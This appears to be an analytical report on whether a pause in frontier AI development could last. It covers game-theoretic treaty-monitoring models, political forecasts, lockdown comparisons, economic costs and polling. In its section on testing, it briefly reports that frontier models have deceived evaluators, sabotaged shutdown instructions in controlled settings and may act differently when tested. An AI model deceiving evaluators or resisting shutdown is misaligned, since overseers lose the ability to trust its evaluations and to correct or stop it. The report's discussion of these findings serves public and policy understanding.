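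Capability research would fall from 50 per cent of computing power to 5 per cent. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends on the square root of the computing power used, so progress would be about a third as fast at first. But the rule limits only the share of computing power, and the total would keep growing. If the total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5 per cent of it after 20 months would equal 50 per cent of it at the start. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Each adjustment would mean another dispute with the companies, which could use the same process to get the limit relaxed.

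Requiring companies to publish the safety research makes the rule easier to enforce. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors. But companies may avoid using their best algorithms in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start at about 5 per cent and work out the exceptions before going higher.

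Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them continue research while counting it as customer service. This rule would also be harder for officials to use against one company than a limit on estimated risk would be, because the same percentages would apply to every company. That matters because of the dispute over whether the June order singled out Anthropic.

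The group doesn't expect domestic rules to last long. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If China came close, Washington could speed up again. The draft treaty's writers are more pessimistic and think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months.

### The agreement clock

An agreement with China would remove that limit, but Gan argues that it would have its own time limit. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research, and either could secretly resume it.

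The follower makes most of its progress by picking up what the leader has discovered. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs more than six months to close a six-month gap. Let u be the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

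catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, u is 3.9 and the ratio is 2. A six-month lead then gives 12 months of catch-up time. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also starts from 12 months.

The leader has those 12 months, called the response window, to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own research. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window equals the catch-up time. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

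Gan then asks how much monitoring it takes to make cheating a bad bet. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without being answered in time gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 from racing. Suppose inspectors would make m findings a month on average, and the window is w months. They miss the cheat with probability e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

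1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which works out as m ≥ 0.383 / w. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs.

There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. The pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m, so neither will accept more than

m = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The most monitoring the parties will pay for is just enough when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the agreement costs more to police than it is worth.

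| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained, even if no country has violated the pause.

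In the model, inspectors at the start need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds. Many legislators would probably want a chance closer to 90 per cent, but reaching 90 would require m = 0.192, more than three times what either country would pay.

Gan tests how far various changes move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
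|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In Gan's analysis, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of the pause to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring does not mean the pause would collapse then, because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart at 36 months.

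Cheaper monitoring may not be enough for Plan A, whose pause lasts 60 months. The plan caps growth in the production of computing power, but still allows production to quadruple every year, or double every six months. A tighter cap would slow that growth, but chip makers would fight it.

### How much the dates mean

Gan assumes the payoffs and takes much of the calibration from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan has no evidence for how much each country values survival or strategic control. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with the scenario's own, under which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond if the follower cheated, and the follower would know this.

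The example also depends on what counts as winning. Gan's follower wins by overtaking the frozen leader. But if the leader waits out the 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A secret advance therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade sounds far more reassuring than Gan's 12 months partly because it is the time needed to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan's figure is the time needed to catch up.

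The model's most important assumption for the question of rising economic costs is that pausing saves money. Each country spends 0.8 on development if it races and loses 0.2 if it pauses. This saving of 0.6 is part of the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating. The model doesn't include a pause whose cost grows as the forgone benefits of AI accumulate.

Gan's formulas make it easy to see how much this matters. If pausing costs 0.3 instead of 0.2, the pause is worth 1.4 more than racing, and the critical window becomes

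ln(2.2 / 1.4) / (1.4 / 27) = 8.7 months

Catch-up time falls below 8.7 months between months 11 and 12, so a small extra cost shortens the agreement by about seven months. If pausing costs 0.5, still less than racing costs, the critical window is 13.6 months and cooperation is never supportable. An economic cost that rose during the pause would raise the critical window while the actual window shrank.

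The argument that a growing stock of chips leaves less time to catch a cheat is more reliable than any of the dates. If negotiators plan for the same level of inspection throughout a five-year pause, it will probably be too little.

### Self-interest and the fear of losing control

In Gan's account, governments need inspectors because each would rather cheat than cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that if governments are afraid enough of losing control of superintelligence, each would pause out of self-interest as long as the other did.

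In their model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control, which falls on both. A state should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

In the model, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing state's superintelligence stays under control, set at 0.85. P is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. B is the boost from racing and equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology.

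For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with W = 1, P = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the condition becomes

C ≥ 1 / 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

If its rival pauses, a state in the model will also pause as long as it considers losing control only about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A government that took extinction seriously would surely put that ratio higher. If the rival races, the ratio must be at least 8.9 for the state to pause. Between those values, each state will pause if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

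The weaker state is harder to persuade to pause when its rival has a lead. If the leader is almost certain to win when both pause, racing more than quadruples the follower's small chance of winning. Racing also adds little risk of catastrophe, because the follower's superintelligence is dangerous only if the follower wins. The follower will therefore pause only if C is above about 4.2. This complicates an agreement in which the United States is ahead and China has to be willing to stay behind.

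The threshold of 1.59 is low partly because of how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses can still win. Even against an equal rival that is racing, it has an 18 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and if both pause, one of them gets there safely. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Suppose instead that a mutual pause leaves both with nothing, while a state that races alone is certain to get superintelligence. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, and pausing is better only if

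C ≥ 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7

That value for extinction is still plausible, so the paper's main argument holds, but it requires considerably more concern about extinction than the published threshold suggests.

The model also doesn't address how long a pause would last. In it, each state chooses once, the pause has no economic cost, and only two countries matter. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that a ruling party facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest. The outcome depends on how large politicians believe C to be, and the researchers cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024 as signs that this belief is growing. But it could weaken during a pause, when nothing would be visibly going wrong. Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026 and signed a safety accord two weeks later, so political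 estimates of C can evidently change quickly.

### A pause that fails

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, who works on international AI policy, predicts that a campaign for a pause would fail and leave AI safety worse off. He wrote after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Moderate Democrats condemned the bill within hours. The idea of a pause attracts the left and right flanks of American politics, and Leicht argues that moderates distrust anything both flanks support.

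He thinks a pause that did pass would be worse than none. Its backers would include people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies, who outnumber those worried about catastrophe. With an election coming, they would pursue the easy part, a domestic ban, and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to another country, perhaps an authoritarian one.

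Leicht also expects lasting damage if the campaign fails. Legislators could denounce the pause to look moderate, and milder safety rules might lose support by association. Advocates reply that an extreme proposal makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates are asking for a milder version of the same thing, and he saw no moderates doing so.

His forecast has been partly right. Limits on data centres proved popular with voters and with candidates of both parties in 2026, so the idea has spread well beyond the political extremes. Amodei and Altman have both endorsed pacing, a milder version of a pause, although nobody can tell whether the campaign for a pause helped. But the moratoria that passed closely match his warning, since they deal with power, water and land, and developers mostly build elsewhere.

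The AI Futures Project disputes that a pause by the United States alone would give China the lead. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. American companies could also use the time to improve their security, which might lengthen their lead by making their work harder to steal. This is a fair answer for a pause of up to a year, but it doesn't address a ban that Congress finds hard to repeal.

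Like Leicht, the campaigners Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on data-centre construction. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres, and they want to prohibit superintelligence itself. One can therefore support a pause without supporting the version Leicht attacks. Leicht's argument, however, is that campaigners like them won't decide what Congress passes.

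### A pause that never ends

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made nearly the opposite forecast in 2023. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, and warned that a pause meant to be brief could turn into such a ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. The last German reactors closed in 2023.

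Barnett expects the same pressure in AI because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. If the law required proof, developers might not manage it for decades. Chips would also accumulate during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability, which would be a reason to extend it again. People who feared for their jobs would want to keep the ban whether or not the original danger remained.

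Barnett doesn't think a long pause would hold by itself. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit from other countries' taxes. Training also keeps getting cheaper. He suggested that 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's upper limit for training, might eventually be enough for human-level AI, and in 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. Governments that wanted to keep a ban for decades might therefore have to monitor ordinary computers and restrict what researchers say to each other, and Barnett fears this would take something like a global police state.

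The draft treaty's writers accept that governments could abuse its powers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because a successful race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also argue that the research ban would avoid the need to monitor home computers, since small machines can't become dangerous if algorithms never improve. They would rather have an agreement that can last for decades and end it early than have one that expires too soon. That makes sense if governments will end it once the danger has passed, which Barnett doubts.

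Plan A deals with the problem better. It sets a year for the restart and lets AI at the level of human experts keep working during the pause, so companies and governments can see what they would gain by going further. *Plan A by AI 2040* also includes an alternative, Plan S, which is a near-total pause of unspecified length, but judges it less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly and there would be less to share out.

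The German case is better evidence about domestic bans than about treaties. Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of electricity, and it didn't have to worry that France would gain a decisive military advantage by keeping its own. A country that stopped training AI while its rival continued would have that worry throughout the pause. The 2026 restrictions on frontier AI also show little sign of becoming permanent, since all the completed halts ended within weeks. Data-centre moratoria resemble the German case more closely, because residents like them and councils keep renewing them.

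If Congress passed a moratorium without a treaty, Leicht and Barnett could both be right. American voters might keep it in force for decades, as German voters did with the nuclear phase-out, while companies trained their models in countries that had not agreed to stop.

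## Where lockdowns and AI restrictions differ

Some supporters of halting AI use the first COVID-19 lockdowns as a model. In early 2020, few people could find out whether they were infected, so governments kept everybody apart until testing and contact tracing allowed narrower measures. These supporters argue that developers should likewise stop until researchers can tell dangerous models from safe ones. They also argue that countries accepted enormous economic losses to prevent deaths from COVID-19, and that preventing extinction would justify far larger ones.

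People who reject the comparison disagree about why it fails. Some expect an AI pause to be easier to sustain than a lockdown, because hardly anyone's daily life would change. Others think the pandemic led opponents of emergency restrictions to organise and made the public less willing to accept new ones.

The original argument is mostly about whether a pause would be worth its cost, but a restriction can be worth its cost and still not last. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up 70 per cent or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 per cent risk of extinction. No lockdown cost nearly that much. But elected governments answer to voters, and a voter who thinks the risk is near zero would give up almost nothing to remove it.

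### Who has to comply

A lockdown needs millions of people to change their behaviour every day, while a training pause needs the cooperation of a few leading developers and the firms that supply and house their chips. The decline in distancing during 2020 therefore has no close equivalent in AI. Researchers may get restless during a pause, but their employer can cut off their access to the computers.

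In 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training large AI systems. Brookings' response, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, argues that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have countless legitimate uses. That is still a good objection to a ban on small experiments, but it is weaker against a ban on frontier training, which needs data centres big enough to strain a power grid.

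Compliance should be easier to maintain with AI restrictions than with lockdowns because there are so few firms to watch, but each violation matters more. A lockdown can still prevent most infections when a tenth of a city ignores it, but if one developer in ten ignores a pause, that developer may build the model the pause was supposed to prevent.

A few firms can also lobby better than millions of tired citizens. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that each member of a small group gains enough to make the effort worthwhile. The AI industry already spends money on elections. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Alex Bores became one of the industry's top targets during his failed bid for Congress in New York. An AI restriction is therefore less likely than a lockdown to fail because people tire of it, and more likely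 to fail because a government formally loosens it.

### Losses and forgone gains

Lockdowns took away wages, customers and social contact that people already had, while a training pause leaves existing models running and delays better ones. There is good evidence that people mind losing what they have more than waiting for something better.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. Other students chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Everyone would go home with either a mug or cash, so the two groups faced the same choice, except that the owners would be giving something up. The median owner wanted $7.12, while the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12.

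Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from later research and found that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that this is not a general law, because the effect depends on context and some of it may be inertia. Experiments with mugs and small bets are also very different from AI policy. Still, if voters did weigh forgone gains half as heavily as losses, the effect in the illustrative model would be the same as halving a restriction's cost, which extended its lifespan by about 14 months.

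Some AI restrictions would take away services that people already use. Examples are a deployment moratorium that covers released models and a compute cap low enough to make companies ration access. By August 2025, 55 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51 per cent used it for research, up from 37 per cent, even as opinions of AI grew worse. This suggests that people who dislike AI may still object to losing it.

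This gives authorities a reason to act before a model's release, as the US government did with GPT-5.6 but not with Fable 5. People may also measure losses against what they expected to have, not just what they already have, as the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006. If so, an investor who has paid for years of expected rapid growth would experience a pause as a loss immediately.

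### How much a pause would cost

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is $68 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of US output. By comparison, New Zealand lost about 12 per cent of its output in a single quarter of lockdown. A pause on training would also leave Anthropic free to sell access to its existing models.

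The company's commitments are more worrying. Its securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which comes to

895 / 68 ≈ 13 years

of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing or raises a great deal more money, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. If a pause stopped that growth, the cloud companies, chip makers and lenders that planned around its payments would lose money too. Anthropic might be able to resell some of the computing power or renegotiate. But commitments on this scale weaken the argument that a pause costs only future gains, because companies have already promised to spend those gains.

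The wider economy depends on AI mainly through investment. The St. Louis Fed describes the surge in spending on hardware, software and data centres as an important driver of US growth in the first half of 2025. This spending adds less to US output than its total suggests, because much of the hardware is imported. In a hypothetical case, if a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that goes on imported servers, the project adds only $40 billion directly to US output. Cancelling it would cost the United States that $40 billion and Asian suppliers the other $60 billion. The reliance on imports therefore reduces opposition to AI restrictions in the United States but increases it in places such as Taiwan, whose help a compute cap would need.

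Sales of AI services abroad contribute very little to the US economy so far. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts US exports in the category that includes them, along with a lot of ordinary computer services, at an annual rate of around $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and imports at $19 billion. So the economic damage from a restriction would depend mostly on whether companies stopped building data centres. A training pause wouldn't require them to stop, although investors might lose interest in new data centres if there were no new models to train in them.

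### Why the cost grows

Lockdowns did the most economic damage at the start. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated at the time that output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its pre-pandemic level. In January 2021, under another national lockdown, the gap was about 9 per cent. It was smaller partly because more workplaces stayed open, but also because people had learned to work from home and restaurants had learned to sell takeaways.

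A training pause works the other way round. On its first day, everyone has the same models as the day before. Suppose the best model is worth 100 a month to its users and that, without a pause, this value would grow by 5 per cent a month. The monthly loss after t months is then

100 × (1.05^t − 1)

which is 5 after one month, 80 after a year and about 220 after two years. These numbers are invented too, but the shape of the curve matters more than the numbers. A cost that starts near zero makes a pause easier to begin than a lockdown and harder to continue. The halts of 2026, which lasted weeks, are therefore poor evidence about the second year of a pause.

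Customers might not feel the loss so soon. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, another reply to the 2023 letter, points out that many applications of AI will take years to develop and adopt. Companies that are still learning to use today's models won't immediately miss the next ones. But if AI speeds up AI research, the value of the forgone models would grow faster and faster.

The danger that a pause prevents would probably grow too, since the models it stopped would have been more capable. In principle the benefit could keep pace with the cost for years, but the cost would be much easier to see.

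### The prevention paradox

In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for a measure that does a lot of good across a population but offers little to each person in it. During the pandemic, people also used it to mean that a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. If a lockdown works, few people die, and the public then compares a large cost with a small number of deaths. The right comparison is with the deaths that would have happened without the lockdown, which nobody can count.

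Researchers can only estimate how many deaths lockdowns prevented. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) calculated that restrictions and other measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Critics objected that this estimate included deaths that voluntary precautions would have prevented anyway. Experts disagreed about how much the restrictions had achieved, even with daily death counts and a well-understood disease.

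Studies from the pandemic support parts of the paradox. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast unchecked infections grow, and that correcting this mistake increased support for distancing. Dominik Schraff (2021) used Dutch surveys from the start of the pandemic and attributed a rise in political trust more to rising infections than to the lockdown. If people support a restriction because they can see the danger, a restriction that removes the danger will tend to lose support.

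New Zealand is a counterexample, since voters there rewarded a government that had kept deaths very low. But they could compare their country with Britain and the United States. A worldwide AI pause would leave no country for comparison. If one country paused alone, its citizens would see rivals getting richer and apparently coming to no harm until any disaster happened. A disaster abroad might also harm the country that had paused.

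Evidence from natural disasters is also discouraging. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparedness. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

Smaller accidents could partly make up for this. OpenAI halted training twice, both times after incidents that its staff could identify. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare opinion on AI with opinion on nuclear power, which has shifted sharply after prominent events. Support for a pause might therefore rise after each accident and fade in between.

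Some of a pause's costs are just as hard to see. The R Street Institute cites Cleveland Clinic research on using AI to detect strokes and cancers early, and warns that a pause could delay such advances. Existing tools would keep working, but better models might find new treatments sooner, and some patients would die waiting for them. Those patients could never know that an earlier treatment would have saved them, so they can't campaign against the pause the way companies that lose sales can.

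### No trial for a safe model

Vaccines gave governments a test that people could understand. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, against 8 who received the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was

1 − 8/162 = 95 per cent

Months before the trial results, the US regulator had said it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective. Once the results were in, governments could plan deliveries and reopening around actual dates.

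Researchers have no comparable test for a safe AI system. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they could easily miss a rare failure. If a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A popular model may perform millions of tasks a day, so a rate just under that limit could still mean thousands of serious failures daily.

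Unlike a vaccine, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that frontier models have deceived evaluators and sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled settings.

Without an agreed test for when to end a pause, people start arguing about ending it well before its last day. Brookings predicted that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, some to lift it and others to replace it with different rules. Companies wouldn't know whom to hire or what to build. That uncertainty would also make a pause harder to sustain, because its supporters couldn't tell the people bearing its economic costs how much longer it would last.

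### Rivals

If one country restricts AI development, a rival developer can respond by speeding up, whereas a virus does not spread faster because one country has locked down. New Zealand could protect itself from other countries' outbreaks by closing its border, but that would not protect a country from a rival whose more capable models gave it a military advantage. This is probably the difference that counts most against an AI pause, and it gets worse as the stock of chips grows, because other countries would have less time to respond if one cheated.

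The R Street Institute cites the Soviet Union, which joined a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and then raced to develop them. This is a fair warning, but the treaty had no inspection system, so the example is better evidence against trusting a rival's promise than against an agreement with inspectors.

No government needed to be persuaded that COVID-19 could kill its own citizens. Rivalry over AI would matter less if governments became convinced that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the country that built it as well as its rivals.

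### What the polls say about cost

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slowly". Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

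Polls find similar majorities for an AI pause, whatever condition would end it. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from August 2025, 67 per cent favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, though the institute campaigns for a pause, so its wording deserves some suspicion. Congress could pass regulations in a few months, while a proof of safety might take decades. The similar results suggest that people weren't thinking much about how long the pause would last, whereas duration mattered most in the German lockdown experiment.

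Several polls did mention a cost. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports a Harris poll that set careful development against faster breakthroughs. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey about keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Fox News asked about staying ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and later about promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

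| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Chose caution | Chose speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, May 2025 | Slower breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Less chance of staying ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Less priority for innovation | 80% | 19% |

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* similarly found in April 2026 that a majority supported stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But 79 per cent of respondents in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. None of these questions specified the size of the cost or who would pay it.

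One poll did include a price, though the question was about building AI infrastructure rather than restricting AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37 per cent supported a local data centre. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by more than the next $45 did. If people reacted the same way to a pause that cost them $5 a month, support for it could fall from 64 per cent to about 50 per cent. That is a guess, since people may be more willing to pay for their own safety than for a technology company's benefit.

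Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 per cent to 21. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety rules. The sample came from volunteers on web panels, but the effect of changing the alternative is large. A government that wanted to end a pause could therefore offer standards in its place, and most voters might well prefer them.

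Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for AI rules that varied in their purpose, in who wrote the rules and in whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than those meant to promote innovation. This preference was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. People with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Public support for a joint pause therefore looks weakest in China, one of the countries an agreement would most need to include.

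The 2026 poll that Gold describes, commissioned by a group Bores launched, found that half of registered voters thought AI was moving too fast, though AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The fights over data centres show that local opposition can decide votes, but a training pause does not affect a particular place the way a data centre does. A president who loosened a pause could expect most voters to disapprove but few to change their vote because of it.
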